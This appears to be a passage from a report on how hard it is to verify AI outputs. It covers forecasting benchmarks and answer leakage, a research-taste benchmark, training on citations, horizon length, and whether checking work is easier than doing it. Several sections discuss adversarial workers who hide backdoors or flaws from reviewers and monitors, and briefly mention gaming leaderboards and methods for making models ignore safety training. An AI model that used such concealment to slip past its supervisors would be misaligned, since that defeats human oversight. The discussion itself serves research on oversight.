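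The choice of questions can also give the answer away. Suppose a researcher running a back-test in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows the date of the test can work out that the answer is no, because a "yes" could not have been settled until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 3.8% of one published question set and 10% of another had such flaws. Questions written from news reports have a different problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

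Even a small leak can matter when scores are close. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system with a back-tested Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers found leaks in only 1.65% of its search results, but it would not take many leaked answers to produce a lead of 0.003. They also tested the system on 64 markets that were still open, but said this was too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market consensus.

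### Forecasting benchmarks

Asking about the future and waiting for the outcome is more reliable. *ForecastBench*, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this with 500 questions a round. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data series such as share prices. On its scoring scale, 100% is perfect and, as Epoch AI explains, 50% is no better than an uninformed guess.

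In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. A test comparing the accuracy of the leading system, from Cassi AI, with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. P-values this high mean that the tests did not detect a difference in accuracy, but they do not show that there is none.

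On the market questions alone, the superforecasters led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 in April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). In August, Cassi's system led them by 76.6 to 75.6, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a recalculation of the results by a pseudonymous analyst. The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and their score fell because the benchmark rescales its results as new questions resolve.

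Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells human forecasts, but the institute itself lists the age of the human data as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Entrants can also see a recent market price for each market question. Dominus calculates that submitting that price would score about 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once he allowed for the number of tests. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. Much of the apparent forecasting skill on these questions may therefore come from the people who trade on the markets. A supervisor who needs a forecast on something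 no market covers can't count on the same performance.

Scores are also close on Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs contests between people and AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a margin far too small to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points a question. In September 2026, an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

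Leaderboards can reward dishonest forecasts even when they use a proper scoring rule. Paleka and colleagues imagine a contest in which many questions depend on an evenly balanced election. An entrant who picks a winner and bases every other answer on that guess has a 50% chance of an excellent score, and so is much more likely to come first than an honest forecaster. The honest forecaster would score better on average, but first place depends on the scores in a single contest.

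Good results on questions that resolve within months are also weaker evidence of accuracy on distant ones. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters did as well on events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters did on events 60 days away. Even the superforecasters found events harder to predict the further off they were.

Skill may not carry over between subjects either. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Repeated errors in the same direction are much better evidence of a fault than one surprise after a 5% forecast. Some of the experts he consulted doubt that there is a problem. If there is, it affects forecasts of AI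 progress, the subject on which an overall safety assessment depends.

### Training on resolved questions

Developers also use resolved questions to train forecasters. The model gives a probability and, once the outcome is known, receives a reward, often the negative Brier score. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that a model rewarded only for picking the right answer is likely to become overconfident, because it gains nothing by expressing uncertainty. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that under a strictly proper score, the best forecasts earn the highest expected reward, provided that no outcomes leak into the training material. If outcomes do leak, training rewards the model for remembering them.

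Several groups have reported that training improves models' forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of one model with different scoring rules and tested them on 965 questions kept out of training. Every version had a better Brier score than the original model, and its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The versions trained on the Brier score and the logarithmic score each did best on the score used to train them.

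A proper scoring rule can still give a weak training signal. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 50,000 open-ended questions and 2,000 yes-or-no ones. On hard questions, where the model rightly has little confidence in its answer, the Brier score is nearly the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Adding a separate reward for correct answers to the open-ended questions made the model more accurate than training on the Brier score alone, without worsening its Brier score. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier work of this kind improved Brier scores by 5–10%, but warns that too much training on outcomes can push models towards forecasts near 0% or 100%.

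Developers can avoid leaks altogether by training on questions that are still open. *FutureWorld* (2026) did this for eight days in a row, rewarding a model as real outcomes came in. On a fixed set of 500 questions, accuracy generally rose from one day's version to the next. But training at this pace needs questions that resolve quickly. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that outcome rewards are sparse and give little information about which of the model's searches or inferences helped.

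None of this supplies an outcome for a forecast that never resolves. Developers can only train on questions that do resolve and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues consider training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design good tests of whether a model is honest. Its predictions would be easy to score, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent could predict every result correctly and still be no better at telling an honest model from a dishonest one.

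## Why can a two-minute judgement of a research idea be impossible to grade?

A research group has two proposals but only enough people for one project. Its leader reads both and chooses the first within a couple of minutes. This choice depends on *research taste*, judgement about which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that a poor choice of direction can waste a lot of time and money. The leader's choice is also harder to check than an election forecast, because nobody learns what the rejected project would have found.

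### Running both projects

The natural way to grade a choice between two research ideas is to carry out both and compare the results, but few groups can afford this. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic, two people work on a project for four months, each with $15,000 a month for computing. At that scale, carrying out both proposals to grade a choice made in minutes would take 16 person-months and up to $240,000 of computing.

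Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran the test on smaller projects in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 experts to carry out research ideas, some written by other experts and some by a language model. They assigned the ideas at random so that no one could pick a favourite and work harder on it. Reviewers scored the ideas beforehand and the finished work afterwards.

The overall score of the AI's ideas fell by 1.98 points after they were carried out, against 0.63 for the human ideas, according to the summary of the results in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Before the work was done, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher, 4.78 to 4.13, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who chose by the first scores would have favoured the AI's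 ideas without getting more effective results.

Even this test doesn't provide ground truth, because the final scores are still reviewers' opinions, though better informed ones. An experiment shows what happened, but someone still has to judge how valuable the result is. In AI safety, that value may depend on how systems that don't exist yet will behave.

### How TASTE collects judgements

TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) is a benchmark that measures how well AI models can tell which of two safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. It is designed for cases where nobody will carry out the proposed projects.

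Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the fellowship. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a question that might have prompted each one. One question was what research would help when defences score well on a benchmark but novel attacks still get through in real use. They discarded questions that were vague or gave away the original idea, added some of their own, and kept 45. Opus then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automatic selection reduced these to three. This produced 135 proposals of under 300 words each.

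Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judged the proposals, four of them for each question. They scored every proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. This took about six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, spending an hour on every five questions, and revised their scores.

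Each question had two pairs of researchers, so Baig and colleagues could compare one researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not been in that researcher's discussion. The first five rows below cover proposals written for the same question.

| Preferences | Agreement with outside researchers | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% | 328 |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% | 285 |
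| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% | 70 |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 58 |
| After discussion, strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 18 |
| Final benchmark | 77% | 85 |

Agreement of 53% is barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't improve it, and agreement rose clearly above chance only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after talking. The conversation still seems to have contributed, because averaging the two partners' earlier scores gave 57%.

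For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs where one researcher was strongly confident in both scores after discussion and the scores were at least two points apart. They also paired proposals written for different questions, which gave them 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of these, so they capped each proposal at ten pairs, leaving 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

The 77% figure is an estimate because often no outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues instead drew a score for each proposal at random from the outsiders who had read it, and left out ties. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one outsider had scored both, and about 70% without the four proposals that appear most often. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark partly tests whether a model can predict that person's taste.

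### How the models did

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, give or take roughly ten points. The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%.

These scores look much like guessing. The 19 models averaged 52%, and their scores had a standard deviation of about five points, roughly the same spread that guessing on 92 pairs would produce. If they had all guessed independently, we would expect the best to score about 60%.

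Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and rose by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. It also scored 69% on pairs written for different questions when it could see the questions. It scored only 31% on pairs written for the same question, though there were just 18 of these.

Baig and colleagues attribute part of that failure to the models dwelling on how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions had asked judges not to do. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

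### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Baig and colleagues say they have to use human judgement as ground truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify. But a TASTE label is a judge's opinion, so it isn't ground truth in the strict sense. A score of 60% means Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Nobody knows how often Fable 5 or the researchers picked the better project.

Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 77% of the time and do better than chance, a is about 87%, which would make the labels quite good. But researchers who share a mistaken view of what makes projects succeed could also agree 77% of the time while being right only half the time. We can't distinguish these cases from the agreement rate alone.

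Errors in the labels also limit what a high score would mean. If 87% of the labels are correct, a perfect judge would score only 87%, because its correct answers would be marked wrong wherever the label is wrong. A model that had learned the researchers' errors along with their insights could score higher.

The filters add another limit because they remove the cases that people find hard. Of the table's 285 post-discussion comparisons, only 18 meet the requirements of strong confidence and a two-point gap. Filtering is reasonable for a benchmark, since a label that other researchers reject half the time is of little use. But a research leader rarely needs help when one proposal is obviously better, and a good score on clear cases may not carry over to close ones. Even after filtering, most of the outside judgements went against the label on 16 of the 92 pairs.

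Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In about a third, someone had misread the proposal, both researchers found it confusing, or one didn't know about earlier work. More time and better writing would fix many of these. In 23%, the researchers disagreed about a factual question that an experiment could settle at least in principle, such as how widely a technique would work. In 21%, they disagreed about how much weight to give importance, novelty and practicality. There may be no fact that settles this last kind of disagreement, even after both projects are finished.

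When judges disagree this much, a tie is also weak evidence that two groups of proposals are equally good. In a separate comparison without discussions or confidence ratings, researchers preferred AI-written proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time. They also agreed with each other only about half the time, so they might have produced the same result even if one group of proposals had been much better.

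### Two committees for the same papers

Disagreement of this sort also occurs outside AI safety and over longer work. In 2014, the chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. They look back at the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). One committee accepted 43 of the 166 papers and the other accepted 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists. A different committee would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the conference's usual rate, would have had just under a quarter of their accepted papers in common.

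The conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. The two committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and about half of the accepted list would again have changed, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a reviewer's score other reviewers share. They split each score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + reviewer's general harshness or leniency + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

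Here "quality" means only the part of the score that reviewers have in common. With the effect of harsh and lenient reviewers removed, this shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the part specific to each reviewer had a variance of 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't make their judgement correct, either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly if both chose the papers with the most references. Because there was no ground truth about which papers deserved acceptance, Cortes and Lawrence looked at citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores later earned more citations. They conclude that the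 reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

The near-zero correlation is partly expected, because accepted papers mostly have good scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any relationship harder to see. But people rely on taste most when choosing among several good candidates like these.

These reviewers were judging finished papers, with the experiments already done. People judging proposals have less information. Even authors, who know the work best, disagree with their co-authors about how good their own papers are. *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions*, a report on a NeurIPS survey of authors, suggests that this question may have no objectively right answer.

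### Citations as a substitute for truth

Citations record what a whole field went on to use, so they don't depend on a few people's opinions. TastyBench, a 2025 benchmark that Baig and colleagues cite, compares models' preferences with *citation velocity*, the rate at which papers gather citations. This measure is objective, and anyone can look it up. But a paper on a crowded topic can gather citations quickly even if it adds little, while an important paper may wait years for its first readers. A project that nobody carried out has no citations at all, so the measure can't be used to judge whether a group should have chosen differently.

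*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citations to train models. It draws about 720,000 pairs of papers from a set of 2.1 million. The papers in each pair are matched by field and date, but one has significantly more citations. A model called Scientific Judge reads both titles and abstracts, predicts which paper has more citations, and receives a reward when it is right.

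The training worked well by its own measure. It raised the largest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which postdate its training pairs. It also predicted which of two conference submissions had received better review scores 88.5% of the time. The improvement persisted when both papers came from the same academic's circle, so the model wasn't just recognising famous names.

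All these tests measure a paper's reception. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected total number of citations, so by their definition a model that predicts citations has good judgement. They acknowledge that citations are imperfect and can miss papers whose influence comes late. Their matched comparisons reduce some biases but can't remove the effect of fashion on citations and review scores.

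They then trained a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas, using a reward further removed from any outside fact. The model writes several ideas for the same starting paper, Scientific Judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. To test whether the ideas had improved, Tong and colleagues asked three other AI models to choose between Scientific Thinker's ideas and those of the same model before training. The larger trained version won 81.5% of the time.

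That figure might mean that the ideas were better, or that the model had learned what AI judges like. The same paper gives some support to the second explanation. When the researchers replaced Scientific Judge with an ordinary model without citation training, the resulting ideas still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the gain didn't depend on what the judge had learned from citations. The paper lists as a limitation that nobody carried out any of the ideas. Si and colleagues' results are a reason to take that limitation seriously, since their AI-written ideas also looked good until someone tried them.

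### When an experiment can name the winner

Some research choices have a good check. If the question is which of two methods will score higher on a set of standard tests, someone can run both and compare the scores. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of such comparisons, with 1,585 pairs of ideas from AI conference papers.

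Each pair comes from a single paper that tested both ideas under the same conditions on at least three benchmarks. The winner is the idea that did better on more of them. For example, the two ideas might be methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The forecaster sees a description of each method with the results removed. At least one idea in every pair appeared after the model's training data ended. Student annotators checked the pairs against the original papers.

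Ordinary models did no better than chance. GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with a tool that found and summarised related papers. After Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs, it scored 77%. With this many test pairs, luck can't explain the result.

They also compared the trained system with 25 experts in language processing on 45 harder pairs. Five experts judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the size of the system's lead is very uncertain, but the experts showed no sign of being able to pick winners.

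Their votes show why agreement is a poor substitute for truth. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, close to TASTE's 77%. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time, only a little less than the experts did. The experts' majority was right about as often as a coin toss, which nobody could have known without the experimental results.

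The trained system might have done well by learning to recognise the newer method, since published new methods usually beat the old ones. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy didn't depend much on which idea was newer, though the system was slightly biased towards longer and more complicated ideas. They also tested it on unpublished ideas that other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out. It correctly predicted whether the idea would beat an existing method in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6%. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

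Checks of this kind are also easy to collect in bulk. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) gathered 11,488 pairs from 724 public leaderboards, where the scores were already available.

### Taste with and without a scoreboard

Baig and colleagues distinguish research with crisp measures of success from research that is hard to verify, which includes much of AI safety. A choice between two options can fall into either category. An experiment can show which of two methods detects more of the lies in a test set, but it may not show which of two projects will do more to help us detect lies in future models, because the lies in the test set might not resemble the ones that matter.

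Task length can't explain why Wen and colleagues' judgements can be graded and the TASTE judgements can't. Wen and colleagues' experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, and the TASTE researchers spent about six minutes reading each proposal and another four discussing it. Both groups read short descriptions of AI research and said which they preferred. But only Wen and colleagues' judgements can be compared with experimental results.

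As with forecasting, developers can train taste only where results are available, and it is an open question whether that taste would transfer to other choices. Some of what a model learns from benchmark results, such as which kinds of method tend to fail, should help with almost any empirical project. But benchmark results contain no information about whether a benchmark was worth improving on, which is much of what a safety researcher has to judge. TASTE could measure whether such a model agreed with researchers more often after training, but if it agreed less often, TASTE could not show whether the model's taste had become better or worse than theirs.

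## Are the short counterexamples really long tasks in disguise?

Someone who believes in the horizon divide can reply that forecasting and choosing projects are really long tasks. An analyst can give a forecast in a minute and a research leader can pick a proposal in two, but it takes months of events or work to show whether they were right. Similarly, a general can order an invasion in one sentence, but invading a country is still a long task. If we measure a task from its start until its consequences are known, both counterexamples are long, and we should expect that nobody can check them on delivery.

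This reply explains both counterexamples with a single idea. It also fits the fact that a forecast of tomorrow's rain is easier to check than one about the next decade, even if both took equal effort to make.

### Cotra's effective horizon length

The idea of measuring tasks by how long feedback takes to arrive goes back at least to 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when AI might transform the economy. She wanted to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do this. Models learn from many pieces of feedback, so her estimate depended partly on how long a model has to act before it gets each one.

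In an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra gave four examples of how long feedback can take. A language model predicts one word and gets feedback immediately. A model playing the strategy game StarCraft wins or loses after ten minutes. Someone may work on a hard maths problem for an hour before checking the answer at the back of the book. An animal lives for years before natural selection acts on whether it reproduced.

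Cotra called this quantity the *effective horizon length*. Her formal definition, quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, is the average amount of data a model must process to tell, with a given confidence, whether a small change has made it better or worse. She measured it in "subjective seconds", roughly the time a human brain would need to process that much data.

Cotra listed other things besides slow consequences that lengthen this horizon: ground truth that rarely arrives, noisy or biased substitutes for it, chance, and rare inputs that matter a great deal. The forecast of factory accidents is an example of both chance and rare inputs, since testing it would take about 800 cases even if every case resolved overnight.

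Effective horizon length and task length are similar when feedback comes at the end of the work, as in StarCraft, but can differ greatly when feedback comes earlier or later. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* describes the horizon as the length of the feedback loop, which is under a second for balancing a pole on your hand and months or years for running a company. It adds that people learning to run a company probably get much of their useful feedback far sooner.

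A common argument about automating research relies on the same idea. Developers can't train a model directly on the long-term impact of its research, because they would have to wait too long for each result. Cotra mentioned figures for a developer with 100 million training examples, who might process them 100,000 at a time in 1,000 successive steps. Each step has to wait for the results of its own batch. The waiting adds up to about a week if a result takes ten minutes, almost three years if it takes a day, and 5,000 years if it takes five years.

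Running more examples in parallel does not shorten the wait at each step. AI Futures Project likewise points out that an AI in a data centre can't practise founding companies or leading political campaigns a billion times a day.

A supervisor who wants to check one answer has an easier problem, because they have to wait only once. The calculation also assumes that the outcomes lie in the future. A developer who has records of old decisions and how they turned out may not have to wait at all.

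### Three durations

Three different durations are involved in producing and checking an output:

- *Working time* is the time a skilled human needs to produce the output, which is what task length means here.
- *Waiting time* runs from delivery until the fact that settles the matter exists.
- *Checking time* is the time it takes to compare the output with that fact once it exists.

Waiting time and checking time together make up the resolution delay. The figures below are rough illustrations.

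| Output | Working time | Waiting time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain tomorrow | Minutes | One day | Seconds |
| Forecast of whether an event will happen within ten years | Minutes to hours | Up to ten years | Minutes |
| Choice between two research proposals | Minutes | Months if people carry out both, otherwise endless | Days or weeks, and experts may still disagree |
| Formal (machine-checkable) proof | Weeks to years | None | Seconds to hours |
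| Chess move | Seconds to minutes | None | Seconds if it forces a quick checkmate, but impossibly long in most positions |

The reply works well for the two forecasts because they differ mainly in waiting time, but it works less well for the chess move. The rules of chess already determine whether a move keeps a winning position against perfect play, so there is nothing to wait for, but in most positions nobody can do the calculation. The game will be over in an hour or two, but its result doesn't settle the question, because a player can make a good move and still lose by blundering later. Chess programs can give an excellent estimate within seconds, but not a proof. A move can therefore be impossible to check conclusively even though it took little work and the game ends soon afterwards.

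The research proposals support the reply better than the rain example does, because people have to carry out both projects to learn how they compare, whereas rain falls without anyone's work. At the scale of the Anthropic fellowship, carrying them out would take 16 person-months. A defender of the horizon divide could therefore say that choosing the better project is a 16-month task.

But those 16 months are the time needed to check the choice. The leader made it in two minutes, so an AI system that made it instead would have replaced two minutes of human work. Even after both projects are finished, there may be no fact that settles which was more worth doing.

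### If "long" means that the truth comes late

The wait to check an answer can grow without any change in the work that produced it. Suppose an analyst estimates last month's inflation from shop prices three days before the statistics office is due to publish the official figure, and then a strike postpones publication for a year. The estimate and the work behind it stay the same, but if length includes the wait for the truth, the task is now about a hundred times longer.

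That is different from what people usually mean by the length of an AI task. METR's time horizons measure "serial human labor", which doesn't include waiting for the statistics office. Waits can also overlap, so a hundred forecasts that resolve in a year's time all resolve in the same year, while one person would need a century to do a hundred year-long projects.

The defender has to choose what length includes:

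- If it is working time alone, a ten-year forecast is a short task that nobody can check on delivery, and the counterexample stands.
- If it is working time plus waiting time, the forecast becomes long. But a formal proof that took a year to write is long too, and a computer might check it in minutes.
- If it is waiting time alone, the forecast is long and the proof is short, as the defender wants. The horizon divide then amounts to saying that people can't check an output against a fact that doesn't exist yet.

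The last version is true but close to a truism. It is also a claim about when ground truth becomes available, and no longer about the amount of work.

The arguments for the horizon divide no longer apply either. Longer work takes longer to read, has more places where errors can go unnoticed, and makes early choices harder to see beneath later ones. None of this happens to a one-line forecast while the analyst waits for June. The defender also could no longer cite METR's rising time horizons as a sign that people will soon lose the ability to check AI work. Those horizons measure how much human work AI can do, and AI could do much more work without people having to wait any longer to find out whether it was right.

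A more modest reply is that larger tasks tend to have later consequences. A company's ten-year strategy takes more work than its lunch order, and its results also come later. This may well be true of many kinds of work, but a correlation between working time and waiting time supports only the average version of the horizon divide.

### Short judgements that no wait settles

The reply also assumes that the truth arrives eventually. For some short judgements, it never does.

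**Moral and aesthetic verdicts.** It takes a minute to say that lying to a dying patient would be wrong, or that one poem is better than another. Philosophers disagree about whether any fact makes such verdicts correct. Waiting won't create such a fact if there is none, and if there is one, it probably already holds and the difficulty is finding it out. Opinion may converge in the meantime, but people can agree on something false, as physicists once did about the aether.

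**Reports of inner states.** A patient rates her pain as six out of ten. Later events may show whether her injury healed, but not whether her pain was a six or a seven. Her doctor can check whether the rating is consistent with how she moves or with her ratings on other days. A brain scan might help one day, but researchers would have to calibrate it against people's reports of pain, so some of the uncertainty in those reports would remain.

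**What would have happened otherwise.** A patient takes a drug and recovers, and her doctor says the drug cured her. Suppose a large trial found that 80% of patients recover with the drug and 60% without it. If the drug never prevents a recovery, 20 of every 80 patients who recover on it do so because of it, so the doctor has a 25% chance of being right about any one of them. A larger trial would make the 25% more precise, but nobody could tell whether this patient was one of the 20, because nobody can observe whether she would have recovered without the drug.

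**Claims that something is absent everywhere.** A programmer reviews a short program and reports that it has no *backdoor*, a hidden way past its security. A single break-in through a backdoor would disprove the report, but ten years without one wouldn't prove it, because nobody may have used the secret key that opens the backdoor. If the key is 64 bits long, trying all of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities at a billion a second would take about 585 years, and the search would rule out only backdoors that open with a key of this kind.

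A reader can be justifiably confident about a short program if its author wrote it plainly, but someone hiding a backdoor has no reason to do so. In such cases, the supervisor needs to know how hard it is to check the work compared with producing it. People in AI safety have argued about this at length.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Leike expects people to be able to supervise AI partly on the principle that evaluating work is generally easier than generating it. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this intuition comes from a biased sample of problems. Computer scientists use the name *NP* for a class of problems whose solutions are, roughly, easy to verify. In Sudoku, one of Wei's examples, a solver has to try many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in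 NP are harder to solve than to verify. But according to the post, this comparison covers only problems chosen because their solutions are easy to verify.

Its counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Running a program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after ten years could still stop later.

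The main critic in the comments replied that people who delegate work don't have to accept borderline cases. A buyer who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can see that a twelve-inch pile will do. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments, but the buyer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a buyer who asks for a program that halts might receive one that stops only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. The buyer can send it back and ask for a program that obviously halts. Another commenter suggested demanding a proof along with the program and rejecting any proof that is too hard to follow.

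This is good advice for dealing with an honest worker. The post's author answered that an adversary would look for work that seems obviously fine and isn't. Someone verifying security also has to rule out problems on every possible input, because an attacker needs only one. So the author thinks writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure.

The critic agreed that this is true of arbitrary software, but argued that it matters less than it seems, because people can have AI systems search for security holes and check only what they report, as Leike suggests for bugs. If nobody can follow the explanation of a hole, the AI that found it can demonstrate it by breaking in. As evidence, the critic cited some results from a contest for writing C programs that hide malicious behaviour, and judged that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once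 someone pointed them out.

A lack of counterexamples did not reassure the author, because people would also miss a flaw that was hard to recognise. The critic thought researchers could still look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, in fields where a working attack eventually proves that a flaw exists. Such cases would be more informative than either side's intuitions.

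Even if the critic is right about confirming flaws, another commenter's worry remains. At some point the AI reviewer reports no flaws, and the supervisor has to decide how strongly that suggests there are none.

The value of a clean report depends on how often the reviewer finds backdoors that are there. Suppose one program in ten has a backdoor, and the reviewer finds 90% of them and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance of a backdoor falls from 10% to about 1.1%. But if the program's author is skilled enough to hide every backdoor from this reviewer, the chance stays at 10%. Nobody can check the clean report itself, but the supervisor can estimate the reviewer's success rate by planting backdoors and counting how many the reviewer finds. That estimate will be too high if real backdoors are better hidden than planted ones.

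The program's length hardly matters to this argument. A short program can be impossible to classify, and a long one can be easy if its author makes its safety obvious. The debate also compares checking with doing, but a supervisor needs to know whether the check is practical. Auditing a program might take half as much effort as writing it and still take more than anyone is willing to put in.

### Where patience is enough

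The reply is right about the many judgements where delay is the only obstacle. A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day has 365 outcomes after a year, and a supervisor can use them to decide how far to trust the next forecast. A business plan that nobody can judge in January may contain a prediction that a new product will have 10,000 customers by June. A supervisor can ask for predictions like this with the plan, and choose some that resolve while there is still time to change it.

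Records of past cases can remove the wait. A hospital could give an AI system scans from ten years ago and compare its readings with the diagnoses the patients later received. As with back-tests of forecasts, the hospital would have to make sure the system had not already seen the answers.

Records are less useful when past decisions determined which outcomes anyone saw. A bank that tests an AI system on old loan applications knows which of its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have. If the system approves someone the bank refused, the bank can't tell from its records whether the approval was a mistake. The bank could find out about future applicants by lending to a random few of those it would normally refuse, though some of those loans would go bad.

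Early signals can also stand in for a distant outcome. Cotra pointed out that developers can make a slow task easier to learn by rewarding each step in the right direction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later assessment of her report, AI probably won't need a planning horizon of years to match people, since most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do. It adds that the average AI lab employee may not stay for more than a year. If so, many employees do useful work without staying to see how it turns out, and they and their managers must rely on earlier signs of progress.

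Those signs are informative only if they predict the final result, and someone must have seen enough final results to know that they do. Doctors can use blood pressure as an early sign of whether a treatment will prevent strokes because researchers followed many patients long enough to see who had a stroke.

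## How can a proof too long to read be checked?

A mathematical proof can be checked as soon as it is finished, because everything needed to judge it is in its steps. But some proofs have more steps than anyone can follow. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with close links to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he worked on with Anthropic's AI model Claude, is 17,374,215 lines of computer code. At 400 lines an hour, reading it once would take about 22 years of full-time work. One checking program accepted it after about three and a quarter minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

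### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians faced proofs too long to read well before AI systems could write them. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. He and his student Samuel Ferguson had used computers to check a huge number of cases, so the proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After several years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal still published the text in 2005.

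The horizon divide predicts this result. The referees were experts, they had the complete proof, and its correctness was a matter of fact, but the proof was too long for them to check.

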